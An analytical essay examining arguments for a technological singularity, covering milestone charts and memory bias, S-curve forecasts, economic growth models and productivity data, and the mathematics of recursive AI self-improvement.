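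Part of the line comes from how biologists classify animals. The chart's labels include mammals, primates, the ape superfamily, the great-ape family, the genus *Homo*, *Homo sapiens* and modern humans. Each group lies inside the one before it, so each must be younger. A list for the tiger would run through mammals, carnivores, cats, big cats and tigers, and its dates would also get closer together towards the present.

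### A straight line from a history that never speeds up

Imagine a town in which exactly one important thing has happened every year for the last 640 years. The pace of change there has never altered. In 2026 a local chronicler writes down the events that people still remember:

| Event | Years ago | Years until the next event on the list |
|---|---|---|
| Market charter | 640 | 320 |
| Stone bridge | 320 | 160 |
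| Railway station | 160 | 80 |
| Hospital | 80 | 40 |
| Ring road | 40 | 20 |
| Shopping centre | 20 | 10 |
| Sports hall | 10 | 5 |
| Cycle path | 5 | – |

Each gap is half the age of the event that opens it, so the points form a straight line on two logarithmic axes. If the pattern continues, the next gaps last 2.5 years, 1.25 years and so on. They add up to five years, so the town reaches its singularity today. A chronicler with the same habits in 1926 would have dated the singularity to that year.

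The line appears because people remember a smaller share of older events. The town's residents remember one of the 160 important events between 320 and 160 years ago, and also one of the ten between 20 and 10 years ago. This happens whenever the chance that people remember an event is inversely proportional to its age.

The axes can also make the trend look more regular than it is. The gap between an event and the next one can't be longer than the event's age, because the next event has already happened. Every point must therefore lie below the diagonal, and on a chart that runs from ten years to ten billion, even a fairly irregular list looks like a line.

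### Who chose the milestones?

Kurzweil argues that the line does not depend on his choice of events. He prints a second chart with fifteen lists from different sources, including the *Encyclopaedia Britannica*, the American Museum of Natural History and the astronomer Carl Sagan's "cosmic calendar". A third chart reduces them to 28 "canonical milestones", from the Big Bang to the internet. The physicist and forecaster Theodore Modis had collected these data for his own publications and later became one of Kurzweil's sharpest critics.

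Modis (2012), in *Why the Singularity Cannot Happen*, acknowledges weaknesses in the collection. Only twelve of the fifteen lists were independent. Nobel laureate Paul Boyer's list had no dates, so Modis supplied them, and another list consisted of Modis's own guesses. One came from a biology professor's online class assignment. Only Sagan's list gave dates for the whole span from the Big Bang to the twentieth century. The others came from specialists who listed events in their own fields.

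Modis then grouped the 302 entries into clusters using logarithmic time buckets, which are wider the further back they lie. Such buckets tend to produce milestones that are evenly spaced on a logarithmic axis, which is what Modis got. With one exception, the gap between one milestone and the next is 35% to 75% of the time from the earlier one to the year 2000, compared with exactly 50% every time in the invented town.

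Modis himself raises the objection about fading memory. A woman had told him that Facebook belonged on the list because it was as important as the internet, and he wondered whether people in a thousand years would know what either was. He concedes that fading memory "by itself would suffice to explain" the pattern of the milestones. In that case, he adds, the apparent singularity has nothing to do with 2045 or any other year.

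Rough estimates of population and output do show growth speeding up over thousands of years, and they do not depend on anyone's judgment of which events were important. The milestone chart adds little to this evidence. In particular, it cannot show whether change is *still* speeding up, because its recent milestones are events whose importance nobody can judge yet.

### Modis's case for an S-curve

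Modis thinks natural growth always follows an S-curve, and that exponential growth is only its early part. He also rejects Kurzweil's "knee", the point where an exponential curve supposedly turns steeply upwards. An exponential has no such point. It is a straight line on a logarithmic scale, and on an ordinary scale the apparent bend moves if you stretch the vertical axis.

When growth has reached 13% of its ceiling, an exponential is only 15% above the matching S-curve. Modis takes this as roughly the point where the two can be told apart, and concludes that a trend that still looks exponential but already affects society has perhaps a sevenfold increase left. In his example of American oil, an exponential fits total production well from 1859 to 1951, but the later data follow an S-curve.

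To apply this to the milestones, Modis has to turn dates into amounts of change. He defines the importance of a milestone as the change it introduces multiplied by the time until the next one, and assumes that all milestones are equally important:

change = constant / years until the next milestone

If milestones come twice as fast, the formula counts each one as twice as much change. It does not measure change directly, so errors in the choice of events cause errors in the result. Modis then fits two curves to the change per milestone. One is an exponential, in which each milestone brings roughly 2.1 times as much change as the last. The other is a bell-shaped curve, which describes the growth rate along an S-curve. The two curves give very different dates for the next five milestones.

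| Milestone | Exponential | S-curve |
|---|---|---|
| 29 | 2009 | 2033 |
| 30 | 2015 | 2078 |
| 31 | 2018 | 2146 |
| 32 | 2020 | 2270 |
| 33 | 2021 | 2515 |

The exponential forecast predicted that a milestone would arrive every six days by 2022 and that change would become infinite less than a year later. This did not happen, though Modis had warned that the date could be wrong by more than twenty years. The S-curve forecast implies that the rate of change peaked in the 1990s and that the baby-boom generation will have seen more change than any generation before or after it. Because the curve is symmetrical, Modis also infers that the universe will end in about 15 billion years, which seems doubtful because the list of milestones includes human inventions such as the steam engine.

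In a later update in *Forecasting the Growth of Complexity and Change*, Modis says that the milestones the exponential predicted for 2008, 2015 and 2018 did not appear, and he counts this as evidence for the S-curve. He suggests that the milestone the S-curve predicts for around 2033 could be a cluster of advances in AI, robotics, nanotechnology and bioengineering. But people choose the milestones in retrospect, and someone compiling the list today might well include the large language models of the early 2020s. That milestone would be more than ten years later than the exponential predicted and about ten years earlier than the S-curve predicts.

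### The ceiling that moved

Modis's method has had successes. In the late 1980s, when some forecasters feared that AIDS would threaten human survival, he fitted an S-curve to the disease's share of American deaths up to 1988. The curve levelled off at 2.3%, and the actual share stopped rising near that level by about 1995, before better treatment brought it down.

Modis's forecast for the internet was wrong. In a 2005 article, and again in the 2012 chapter, he wrote that American internet use had already reached its ceiling, at 72% of the population. The pause in growth was temporary, and use later passed 90%. He also expected use in the European Union not to rise much above 67%, and suggested that Europeans might accept less change than Americans.

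He had hedged by writing that a new S-curve might begin after about a decade of slow growth. But this is Kurzweil's argument. If a new S-curve can start whenever an old one flattens, an S-curve in the data no longer shows where growth will end.

Kurzweil had answered the general objection in his 2005 book. He agrees that exponential trends eventually meet physical limits, such as the amount of computation that matter and energy can support, but calculates that technology will not come near those limits in this century. Until then, he expects new methods to keep replacing old ones. Modis replies that a series of S-curves also lies within a larger S-curve, which has its own ceiling. He cites the stable chemical elements, which were discovered in four waves over three centuries until none were left to find.

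In Modis's model, a technology develops through a cascade of small S-curves that are short at the beginning, longest in the middle and short again near the end. New products arriving more quickly may therefore mean that a technology is nearly exhausted. Modis concluded that Microsoft Windows was past its midpoint because Windows XP lasted longest and its successor, Vista, lasted only 57% as long. If he is right, shrinking gaps between inventions could be a sign of either acceleration or exhaustion, even when memory hasn't distorted the record.

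The two men agree that growth has a ceiling, but the early part of a growth curve is weak evidence of how high it is. Modis's S-curve for population flattens within this century if he fits it to twentieth-century data, but if he fits it to the last two thousand years, it rises to 1.75 trillion people by 2700, with an uncertainty of up to 75% either way. People may also stop wanting more of something long before it reaches a physical limit, as Modis says they did with faster cars and thinner pocket calculators.

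### Two lists and their singular dates

The Russian physicist Alexander Panov compiled his own list of turning points in the early 2000s, without knowing of Modis's work. It has 20 entries, from the origin of life to the collapse of the communist bloc in 1991, and draws on none of the same sources. The two lists give roughly the same name and date for only one event. Panov also plotted the number of events per year instead of its inverse, the gap between two events. He looked for the date at which this rate becomes infinite and got 2004.

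Korotayev had serious doubts about both lists, including the choice of events and their dates. He changed his mind after fitting a curve to each. For the milestones that Modis collected and Kurzweil used, the best fit is

events per year = 2.054 / (2029 − year)

Panov's list gives almost the same formula, with a numerator of 1.886, a singular date of 2027 and an exponent of 1.01 on the time remaining. Each formula accounts for about 99.9% of the variation. Korotayev concludes that evolution on Earth has followed a simple mathematical law for four billion years.

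The agreement is weaker evidence than it looks. In the invented town, each gap is half the time remaining, so the rate of events is 2 divided by that time, which is nearly the same formula. The main difference is that the town's singular date is the present. Fading memory would put the singular date of a record billions of years long within thirty years of the chronicler's lifetime. Modis and Panov both looked back from about 2000, so any bias from looking back affects them equally, even though independent sources protect a list against one author's quirks. Panov and Korotayev also derived their dates, 2004 and 2027, from the same list, so the choice of method alone moves the date by 23 years.

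If the formula held, the milestones after the internet would have arrived in about 2012, 2020, 2024 and 2026, each as important as the Industrial Revolution. Korotayev instead thinks global change will start to slow down in the late 2020s. He points out that population growth departed from a very similar curve decades before the date when that curve would have reached infinity. His forecast is a guess by analogy, since the formula itself includes no slowdown.

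The economist Graeme Snooks dismisses this way of arguing as unscientific historicism, meaning that it projects a pattern in past events into the future without a theory of what caused them. The historian Akop Nazaretyan nevertheless names Snooks among those who discovered the singular date, although Korotayev notes that Snooks never tried to calculate one. Snooks's criticism applies fully to an argument that only fits a curve to a list of dates. It is less fair to Kurzweil, who proposes a feedback loop as the cause, but that loop is plausible only for some of the events. Engineers use computers to design computers, but it is much harder to explain how the first flowering plants sped up the arrival of the first primates, or why natural selection and engineering should share one steadily rising rate.

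### Inventions per head and changes in a lifetime

Other critics use historical lists to argue that innovation has slowed. In 2005 the physicist Jonathan Huebner took more than 7,000 innovations from a reference book on the history of science and technology and divided the number in each period by the world's population. The rate per person peaked in 1873 and then fell. American patents per person peaked in 1915.

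Huebner's result depends heavily on dividing the number of innovations by world population. Population more than quadrupled between 1873 and 2005, so innovations per head could fall by half while the total number doubled. The rate per head is the right measure of how productive people are as inventors, but people experience the total. His list also has a selection problem, which may work in the opposite direction from the town's. Editors of a reference book may leave out recent inventions because their importance is not yet clear. Readers can therefore use the same kind of source to argue for either a singularity or a long decline.

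In a 2008 essay, the philosopher Alfred Nordmann argued that people who lived through the decades around 1900 saw deeper technological change than people do now. The science fiction writer Terry Bisson makes the same case in *The Singularity*. He writes that our grandparents' generation grew up with firelight and horses and died in a world of electronic networks, where people could travel between any two cities in one long day. He thinks that the singularity has already happened and that the curve of technological change is now flattening.

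Such comparisons are subjective. Someone who cares about transport and housework will find the earlier period more dramatic, while someone who cares about access to information may not. But the difference predicted by Kurzweil's law should be hard to miss. If the rate of change doubled every decade, a person born in 1945 would have seen 64 times as much change by any given age as a person born in 1885. Even if it doubled only every twenty years, the difference would be eightfold. Thoughtful people still disagree about which generation saw more change, which is evidence against a steady doubling of change as people experience it, though not against a doubling of computing power.

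### S-curves for artificial intelligence

Jin, Ni and colleagues (2025), in *Will the Technological Singularity Come Soon?*, apply the idea of successive S-curves to AI itself. They count the notable AI systems that researchers had built by each year from 1950 to 2023 and fit the total with a sum of three S-curves, one for each wave of AI:

L(t) = a₀ + Σ aᵢ / (1 + exp(−(t − mᵢ)/wᵢ))

Here a₀ is a starting value. For each wave, aᵢ is the number of systems it eventually adds, mᵢ is the year it grows fastest, and wᵢ sets how long it lasts. The three waves grow fastest in about 1957, 1993 and 2024, and add about 15, 63 and 1,665 systems. Without a fundamental breakthrough, the third wave levels off between 2035 and 2040. Counts of AI research papers since 2008 give similar dates. Jin and colleagues conclude that the singularity is unlikely in the foreseeable future.

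The number of systems is a poor measure of what they can do. A program that helps solve a famous mathematical problem counts the same as one that sorts photographs. The condition "without a breakthrough" also assumes much of what Kurzweil disputes, since he expects a new method to take over. Two of the three waves in the model did give way to a larger one.

The fit is less decisive than the conclusion suggests. The data end in 2023, but the model has the third wave growing fastest in 2024, so the turning point falls just after the last observation. Modis announced a ceiling for American internet use after seeing it flatten, and he was still wrong. The S-curves fit much better than a simple exponential but only slightly better than a log-periodic power law, which accounts for 99.95% of the variation against their 99.96%. On a standard score that penalizes extra parameters, the two are almost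 tied at 168.9 and 168.6, though the S-curves have a much smaller average percentage error. Physicists use the log-periodic formula for processes that accelerate towards a critical date, at which the formula breaks down. By most of these measures, a curve that levels off and one that ends in a mathematical singularity fit seventy years of AI history about equally well.

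## Is economic and scientific progress speeding up?

Economists weight each improvement by how much people spend on the improved product. By this measure, American progress has not sped up for decades, although computing has improved enormously. A chip that becomes a thousand times faster matters a great deal if computing takes up half of all spending, but very little if it takes up 1%. A list of inventions or AI systems doesn't reflect this difference, because every entry counts equally.

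### Why cheaper computing may not speed up the economy

In *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?* (2021), the economist William Nordhaus works out the conditions under which one fast-improving technology would speed up everything else. In the version he first circulated in 2015, he calculates that the cost of a standard computation fell by 53% a year from 1940 to 2012. But computation cannot replace food, and most production still needs labour, energy and materials.

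The effect on the economy depends on the *elasticity of substitution*, the percentage by which purchases of a good rise relative to other goods when its relative price falls by 1%. Suppose the price of computing halves. If the elasticity is 2, people buy four times as much computing and spend twice as much on it. If it is 1, they buy twice as much and spend the same. If it is 0.5, they buy 1.4 times as much, and their spending falls by nearly 30%.

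Growth in total consumption is the average of growth in each sector, weighted by spending. If the elasticity of substitution between computing and other goods is above 1, computing's share of spending keeps rising, and overall growth approaches the rate in computing. Nordhaus calls this case "cost euphoria". If the elasticity is below 1, spending shifts towards whatever improves slowly, until further progress in computing hardly affects overall growth. This shift is known as Baumol's cost disease, after the economist William Baumol, who described it.

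Consumer demand alone can't push growth above the rate of the fastest sector. Production can, if machines replace labour with an elasticity above 1. The share of income that goes to machines then approaches 100%, and since machines also produce new machines, growth feeds on itself. If we ignore wear and tear, growth near that limit is

growth of output = h + s × Y/K

Here h is the yearly improvement in machines, s is the share of output that people invest, Y is output and K is the stock of machines. If h is 10% and investment adds 6% a year to the stock, output grows by 16% a year. Better machines produce more output per machine, so the 6% rises by a tenth each year and doubles in about seven years. Output is then growing by 22% a year after seven years and 34% a year after fourteen.

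Nordhaus's simulation starts earlier, when labour still earns much of the income. With machines that improve by 10% a year and an elasticity of 1.25, growth "goes off the charts" after about 70 years. By year 80, wages are growing by 200% a year, although workers receive a vanishing share of income. A blog post about the study, *Failed Singularity Model*, points out that growth accelerates in this model even though the rate of innovation stays constant. The curve is a double exponential, not a hyperbola, so Nordhaus defines an economic singularity as the time when growth passes 20% a year.

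### Seven tests on American data

If the economy were heading toward a singularity, several trends should already be visible. Nordhaus's 2015 paper looks for them with one test of consumer demand and six of production.

| What should happen | What happened in the United States | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Spending shifts towards goods whose prices fall fastest | It shifted slightly away from them between 1929 and 2012 | Negative |
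| Productivity growth rises | It averaged 1.3% a year from 1949 to 2014, and slightly less after 1990 | Negative |
| Capital's share of income rises | It rose by almost half a percentage point a year after 2000 | Positive |
| Capital goods get cheaper ever faster, relative to wages | They got cheaper by 1.4% a year in 1960–1990, 1.5% in the 1990s and 0.5% in 2000–2012 | Negative |
| Capital grows much faster than output | It grew more slowly than output in all three periods | Negative |
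| Information makes up a growing share of capital | Software, research and other intellectual property rose from 2.8% of capital in 1960 to 6.4% in 2012 | Positive |
| Wage growth speeds up | It was 1.8% a year in 1960–1990, 2.0% in the 1990s and 1.1% in 2000–2013 | Negative |

Even the two positive results put the singularity far away. In the simulation, growth passes 20% a year when capital receives about 80% of income. At the pace of the early 2000s, capital would reach that share around 2100, give or take twenty years. Information capital would need more than a century to become dominant. Nordhaus tentatively concludes that the singularity "is not near" and suggests repeating the tests as new data arrive.

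The tests are good evidence that no acceleration was under way by the early 2010s. The projections to 2100 are much weaker evidence, because they assume that machines will replace labour no more easily than they did then. A machine that could do most office work would change the elasticity. Direct estimates of the elasticity don't settle the question either, since many are close to 1, the dividing line between the two cases, and others are well below it.

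Hal Varian, who was Google's chief economist, objected that official statistics miss much of what Silicon Valley produces. Nordhaus replies that businesses buy 77% of information technology, and that any benefit to them shows up in the output of their own industries. Consumers' purchases of it are about 2.5% of GDP. He assumes that statisticians understate progress in these products by as much as 10% a year, and calculates that this would lower measured national productivity growth by 0.025 percentage points. But 10% of 2.5% is 0.25 points, ten times his figure. An error of that size would matter for the debate about the recent slowdown, but correcting it would not bring growth close to 20%. It would also barely affect the two tests based on shares of income and capital, because they don't depend on price indexes.

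### Quiggin's knife-edge

The Australian economist John Quiggin took up the same question in *Singularity draft review* (2005), a review of Kurzweil's book. He thought Kurzweil's appeal to Moore's law was the only part worth taking seriously. If chips double in power every two years, computers improve a thousandfold in twenty years. They might then do mostly what they did before at almost no cost, in which case computing's contribution to growth would fade to nothing. Or digital methods might take over one industry after another, as they had taken over photography and music. His example is communications, where technical progress jumped from 4 or 5% a year to about 70% around 1990.

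The outcome depends on whether the elasticity of demand for computation is below or above 1. The economy keeps growing at its familiar 3% a year only if the value is very close to 1, which Quiggin compares to balancing on a knife-edge. He suggests one reason it might stay there: in weather forecasting and many similar problems, each equal gain in accuracy requires multiplying the computing power, so even very cheap computing brings only steady progress.

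An economy can stay close to steady growth for generations even if the elasticity of substitution between computing and other goods isn't exactly 1, because the drift away from steady growth can be very slow. Suppose computing takes 2% of spending and its relative price falls by 10% a year. By Nordhaus's formula, the ratio of spending on computing to all other spending then changes by (elasticity − 1) × 10% a year. Computing would reach half of all spending after about 39 years with an elasticity of 2, about 156 years with 1.25, and nearly 800 years with 1.05.

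Quiggin reissued the review in October 2026 as *The Singularity has been postponed*, subtitled "Like fusion power, superhuman AI is 20 years away". He wrote that the review already contained the analysis economists were now applying to AI. The argument holds up well, but it does not support the title because it leaves both outcomes open. In 2005, Quiggin refused to rule out unprecedented growth and thought even a small chance of it was worth planning for.

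### Are ideas getting harder to find?

If Kurzweil's law holds, researchers should achieve more and more. Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2020), in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?*, tested this by splitting growth into two parts:

growth rate = research productivity × number of researchers

"Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?" estimates the number of researchers by dividing research spending by the wages of highly educated workers. Under Moore's law, the number of transistors on a chip grew by about 35% a year from 1971 to 2014, while the number of researchers rose 18-fold. Research productivity therefore fell to an eighteenth of its former level, or by 6.8% a year. The estimated fall is 8-fold with a narrow count of semiconductor research and 26-fold with a broad one.

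Bloom and colleagues find similar declines in most other fields. American yields of corn, soybeans, cotton and wheat roughly doubled between 1960 and 2015, but the research effort to improve them grew between 3-fold and more than 20-fold, depending on the crop and the kind of research. By one measure, though, research productivity for cotton rose. Research productivity fell in the treatment of cancer and heart disease, and in more than 85% of the companies in their sample. For the American economy as a whole, research effort has risen 23-fold since the 1930s while productivity growth has slowed. Research productivity halves every 13 years, so the country has to double its research effort in that time to keep growth steady.

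"Research productivity" here means *percentage* growth per researcher. Each doubling of a chip's transistors adds twice as many as the one before, and the number of transistors added per researcher rose more than a hundred-thousandfold between 1971 and 2014. Bloom and colleagues accept that a more accurate title might be "Is exponential growth getting harder to achieve?", which is the right question for Kurzweil's law. Chip design was the best possible case for a feedback loop, because designers used each generation of computers to design the next, but they still needed 18 times as many people to keep the same pace.

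The paper measures how quickly progress gets harder with a number, β (beta). The growth rate of technology is proportional to the number of researchers divided by A^β, where A is the level of technology. If the number of researchers is fixed, φ in Sandberg's rule (speed of growth = g × X^φ) equals 1 − β. For chips, β is 0.2 and φ is 0.8, so growth would be slightly slower than exponential. For the whole economy, β is 3.4 and φ is −2.4, so technology would improve much more slowly than exponentially if research effort stopped growing. Chips therefore show the least resistance to further progress of the cases in the study. Their research productivity fell quickly because the industry expanded its research so fast.

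*Draft for comment*, an essay on the paper, argues that ideas can get harder to find without causing stagnation. Growth continues as long as research effort grows fast enough. But people do the research, and population growth is slowing, which makes it harder to keep increasing that effort.

### Gordon and the great inventions

Robert Gordon, an economist at Northwestern University, thinks the most important inventions have already been made. In *The Rise and Fall of American Growth* (2016), he describes how electricity, running water, the internal combustion engine and modern medicine transformed daily life in the century after 1870. Many of these changes can happen only once. Once every house has running water, for example, no later invention can free people from carrying water home. Gordon regards the rapid productivity growth of 1996–2004, when companies adopted the internet, as a temporary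 surge. He expects growth to return at best to the slower pace of 1973–1996.

The argument also weakens Varian's complaint about statistics. Official figures also left out much of the value of anaesthetics, antibiotics and indoor plumbing, and Nordhaus is persuaded that this omitted value was far greater than anything they now leave out for information technology. Correcting for it would make the earlier period look even better.

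Gordon explains the past slowdown better than he predicts the future. Homes can gain running water only once, but that is weak evidence about what people will invent next, and someone in 1870 could not have listed the inventions of the following century. His case also rests on computers that helped people with their work, so he would need a separate argument to cover machines that replace most researchers.

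### What happens if machines do the research?

The loop between output, people and ideas broke when families became smaller. Machines that could do research would restore it. Davidson reasons that AI that replaces workers could make labour grow with output again. He asks whether this could produce "explosive growth" before 2100, which he defines as growth in world output of more than 30% a year.

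A simple version of the argument takes three lines:

Y = A × K

speed of A = c × A^(1 − β) × Y

speed of K = s × Y

As before, Y is output, K is the stock of machines and A is technology, while c and s are constants. Labour doesn't appear in the first line because machines do all the work. The second line is the rule from Bloom and colleagues, with machine researchers whose number rises in proportion to output. Now divide the second line by the third. Y cancels, and it follows that in the long run A^β rises in proportion to K. If we put this back into the third line and leave out the constants, we get

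speed of K = K^(1 + 1/β)

The exponent is greater than 1 for any positive β. With the economy-wide β of 3.4, it is about 1.29, so growth is hyperbolic even though ideas keep getting harder to find. The findings of Bloom and colleagues are strong evidence against an explosion driven by human researchers, but they do not rule out one driven by machines.

The result depends on machines replacing people completely and on nothing else running short. If output also needs land, minerals or other inputs whose supply is fixed, and these account for a share r of production, the exponent becomes 1 − r + 1/β, which is below 1 if r is greater than about 29%. Land and natural resources earn a much smaller share today, but their share could rise sharply if machines multiplied and these inputs did not.

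In *Explosive growth from AI automation* (2023), Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu review the arguments for explosive growth and nine objections, including regulation and physical bottlenecks. They find most of the objections unlikely to be decisive. They conclude that explosive growth is plausible if AI can broadly replace human labour, but that nobody should yet be highly confident of it.

### One task that resists automation

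The word "broadly" matters because a single task that people must still do can hold back all the others. Suppose a firm needs 100 hours of work for each product. Ninety of these hours go to tasks that machines can speed up by 30% a year. The other ten go to one task the firm can't skip, such as a safety inspection, which speeds up by only 2% a year.

| Year | Hours on automated tasks | Hours on inspection | Output per hour of work (year 0 = 1) | Growth over the next year |
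|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 90 | 10 | 1 | 27% |
| 5 | 24.2 | 9.1 | 3.0 | 21% |
| 10 | 6.5 | 8.2 | 6.8 | 13% |
| 20 | 0.5 | 6.7 | 13.9 | 3.5% |
| 30 | 0.03 | 5.5 | 18.0 | 2.1% |

The firm's growth looks like the start of a singularity for about ten years, then falls back to the pace of the inspection. By year 20, the inspection takes more than nine-tenths of the total time, and a further thousandfold improvement in the other tasks would gain the firm almost nothing. This is Nordhaus's case of an elasticity below 1. Charles Jones, who co-wrote the study of research productivity, and Christopher Tonetti apply the same reasoning to the whole economy in *Past Automation and Future A.I.* (2026). In their model, automation speeds up growth only gradually, because tasks that people still perform limit total output.

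Automation still matters despite this bottleneck. The firm produces almost fourteen times as much per hour after twenty years, compared with about one and a half times if everything had improved at 2%. If someone invents a machine that does the inspection, the limit disappears. So the economic case for a break depends less on how good machines become at the tasks they already do than on whether there is still an essential task they can't do.

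### The figures for 2026

The US Bureau of Labor Statistics reported in November that output per hour in American businesses outside farming was 2.1% higher in the third quarter of 2026 than a year earlier. This growth rate was at the low end of its range over the previous two years and close to the average since the Second World War. The whole economy grew at an annual rate of 4.3% in the same quarter, according to a revised government estimate that Axios reported in November. That is fast for the United States, but part of the growth came from building AI rather than using it.

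Jason Furman, who chaired President Obama's Council of Economic Advisers, estimates in *The AI Boom's Two Engines* (November 2026) that building data centres has so far raised GDP by about 0.3%. The gain is small for such a large investment boom because most of the money goes to imports. Adding the spending that followed from higher share prices brings the gain to about 0.6%. Furman calls the signs of productivity gains from AI "debatable and not large".

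Nordhaus's productivity test is therefore still negative, but his test of capital's share of income may have become more positive. The International Business Times reported in December that employees' pay and benefits came to 49.6% of gross domestic income in the third quarter, and that 2026 may be the first year they fall below half since records began in 1929. The rest includes rents, taxes on production and the earnings of the self-employed, so not all of it is income from machines. The fall fits a shift from labour to capital, but it doesn't show that AI caused the shift.

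### Is the effect only delayed?

Weak productivity figures could also mean that firms have not yet learned to use existing technology well. Thomas Edison opened his first power stations in 1882, but electricity did not bring a surge in American factory productivity until the 1920s. The economic historian Paul David explained in *The Dynamo and the Computer* (1990) that factories first had to replace a central steam engine with many small motors and rearrange their floors. Measured productivity may even dip at first during such a change, because the costs of reorganisation appear in the statistics at once and the benefits come later.

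However, we can predict how a delay would affect growth. Suppose productivity has been growing by 2% a year, and new technology suddenly lets the best possible productivity grow by 10% a year. If firms close 5% of the gap between actual and possible productivity each year, actual growth rises to 2.4% after one year, 3.8% after five and 5.1% after ten. Growth of 2.1% in 2026 is compatible with a jump that began in 2025, but the same growth in the early 2030s would not be. If firms closed only 1% of the gap each year, growth would still be about 2.4% after five years, and we could learn very little from the national figure.

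Spending in the industries that adopt AI first should show sooner whether the problem is delay or a bottleneck. If it is only delay, these industries should grow quickly as AI gets cheaper, and AI's share of total spending should rise as others follow. If a bottleneck is holding the economy back, AI should transform a few activities while spending on it levels off. Quiggin applied this question to AI companies in November 2026, when he reposted his old review as *The singularity and the knife-edge*. He expects them to take over the economy if superintelligent agents emerge. Otherwise, AI may transform coding and mathematics but leave most other work unchanged, in which case investors will lose most of the money they have put into data centres. He found the second outcome "a bit more plausible", citing a chart that showed spending on AI computation flattening out, but added that nobody can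 tell for sure.

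## Would machines that design better machines bring the break about?

AI researchers make tools they can use in their own work. If machines did all of that work, each improvement would make them better researchers, and progress could accelerate for some time before national productivity figures showed it. Whether this would bring the break about depends on how much each improvement helps with the next.

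### Good's argument and Vinge's

In 1965, I. J. Good defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses every person in all intellectual activities. He argued that because designing machines is one of these activities, such a machine could design better machines than people can. He concluded that there would "unquestionably" be an intelligence explosion, and that the ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention people needed to make, provided it was docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control.

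This reasoning supports at least one further step. If people could build the machine, a better designer should be able to build a better one. But Good did not say how much better the next machine would be or how long it would take to design, and an explosion depends on both. A successor that is 1% better and takes a century to design would also fit his argument.

In *Technological Singularity* (1993), Vinge extended the argument to any intelligence greater than ours. He named four routes to it. Computers might "wake up", and so might large networks together with their users. People might become so closely linked to computers that the combination counts as superhuman. Or biologists might improve the human brain directly. Vinge thought several routes made success more likely, and that linking people with computers was probably easier than building an artificial mind from scratch.

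Vinge wrote that "the superhumanity is the essence of the Singularity", so fast change alone would not produce one. He thought von Neumann had been talking about ordinary progress. Without superhuman intelligence, people would get "a glut of technical riches, never properly absorbed". Vinge compared animals, which adapt about as fast as natural selection lets them, with people, who can test ideas in their heads and solve many problems thousands of times faster. Minds that ran such tests much faster than ours would open a similar gap.

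Vinge also wrote that if no runaway comes, hardware would stop improving because nobody could automate the design work, and we would have very powerful machines that never "woke up". So he regarded automating design as the step everything else depends on.

### Chalmers's three premises

The philosopher David Chalmers turned this reasoning into a formal argument in *The Singularity: A Philosophical Analysis* (2010). He uses "AI+" for a machine more intelligent than any human, and "AI++" for one at least as far beyond the most intelligent human as that human is beyond a mouse.

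| Premise | Claim | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| Equivalence | There will be human-level AI within centuries | Blind evolution produced human intelligence, so engineers should be able to copy a brain or find another way |
| Extension | If there is human-level AI, there will be AI+ within decades | People will probably build AI by a method that they can go on improving |
| Amplification | If there is AI+, there will be AI++ within decades | AI+ will be better than people at designing AI, its successor will be better still, and so on |

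It follows that there will be AI++ within centuries. Each premise carries the condition "absent defeaters", meaning that nothing prevents the machines from developing or using their abilities. Hutter (2012), in *Can Intelligence Explode?*, lists the obstacles that Chalmers considers. Some are structural, such as diminishing returns or a limit to possible intelligence. Others are disasters, deliberate prevention, or disinclination. Both Hutter and Chalmers consider disinclination the most likely obstacle.

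The amplification premise needs a further assumption, that an increase in intelligence brings a proportionate increase in the ability to design intelligent systems. Suppose a machine 10% more intelligent than its designer can only design a successor 5% more intelligent than itself, that successor can only design one 2.5% more intelligent, and the gains keep halving. Intelligence then levels off about 21% above that of the original designer. The argument can therefore fail even if every machine designs a better one.

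Chalmers's timescale is also much longer than Vinge's "blink of an eye". Decades between AI+ and AI++ would give people time to react, so someone could accept his whole argument and still expect, like Max More, a surge rather than a sudden break.

### When do shrinking intervals add up to a date?

Hutter quotes a short argument that Eliezer Yudkowsky made in 1996. Hutter considers it the most compelling case for a singularity and traces it to the computer scientist Ray Solomonoff. Suppose computers double in speed with every two years of research, and AI systems running on those computers take over the research. The first doubling takes two years. The AI researchers then think twice as fast, so the second doubling takes one year, the third takes six months, and so on. The total time stays under four years, however many doublings there are.

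The table compares this case with two others. In one, the intervals also shrink towards zero, from 2 years to 2/2, 2/3, 2/4 and so on. In the other, each interval is 10% longer than the last.

| Generations completed | Each takes half as long | 2 years, 2/2, 2/3, 2/4 … | Each takes 10% longer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 years | 2 years | 2 years |
| 5 | 3.9 years | 4.6 years | 12 years |
| 10 | 4.0 years | 5.9 years | 32 years |
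| 20 | 4.0 years | 7.2 years | 115 years |
| 100 | 4.0 years | 10.4 years | 276,000 years |
| No end | 4 years | no limit | no limit |

Each generation in the middle column takes less time than the last, but that isn't enough to produce a singular date, because the total time still grows slowly without limit. If every generation doubles the machines' ability, the result is close to a double exponential, the curve that Kurzweil prefers. Ability would still double a hundred times in ten years, which would look like an explosion to anybody living through it.

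A minimum time per generation would also rule out the mathematical singularity, where ability becomes infinite, but it wouldn't necessarily prevent the break. If nobody can train a new model in less than three months, the time per generation stops halving there, but ability still doubles four times a year, a sixteenfold gain.

### Returns to research effort

Yudkowsky's example contains a hidden assumption. Every doubling takes two years of research as the researchers experience it, so the problems never get harder. Bloom and colleagues found that they do get harder in most fields, and their rule lets us include this. Let A be the efficiency of AI methods, meaning how little computing power they need for a given level of ability, and let R be research effort:

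growth rate of A = c × R / A^β

Here c is a constant, and β measures how quickly further progress gets harder. Now suppose that machines do all the research and that the number of chips is fixed. If AI methods become twice as efficient, the same chips can run twice as many AI researchers, so R rises in proportion to A:

growth rate of A = c × A^(1 − β)

The growth rate rises if β is below 1 and falls if β is above 1. Economists usually express this with the *returns to research effort*, which equal 1/β in this rule. They are the number of times A doubles, in steady growth, for each doubling of research effort. Each doubling of A takes 2^(β − 1) times as long as the one before, which gives the following results if the first takes a year:

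| Returns to research effort | Time for each doubling, compared with the last | Total time for endless doublings |
|---|---|---|
| Unlimited (problems never get harder) | 50% | 2 years |
| 5 | 57% | 2.3 years |
| 2 | 71% | 3.4 years |
| 1.2 | 89% | 9.2 years |
| 1 | 100% | no limit |
| 0.5 | 200% | no limit |

Each doubling of A doubles the number of researchers. Progress speeds up if each doubling makes the next one less than twice as hard, and slows down if it makes the next one more than twice as hard. Good's claim that an intelligence explosion would "unquestionably" follow therefore holds only if returns exceed 1. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) make the same objection in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*.

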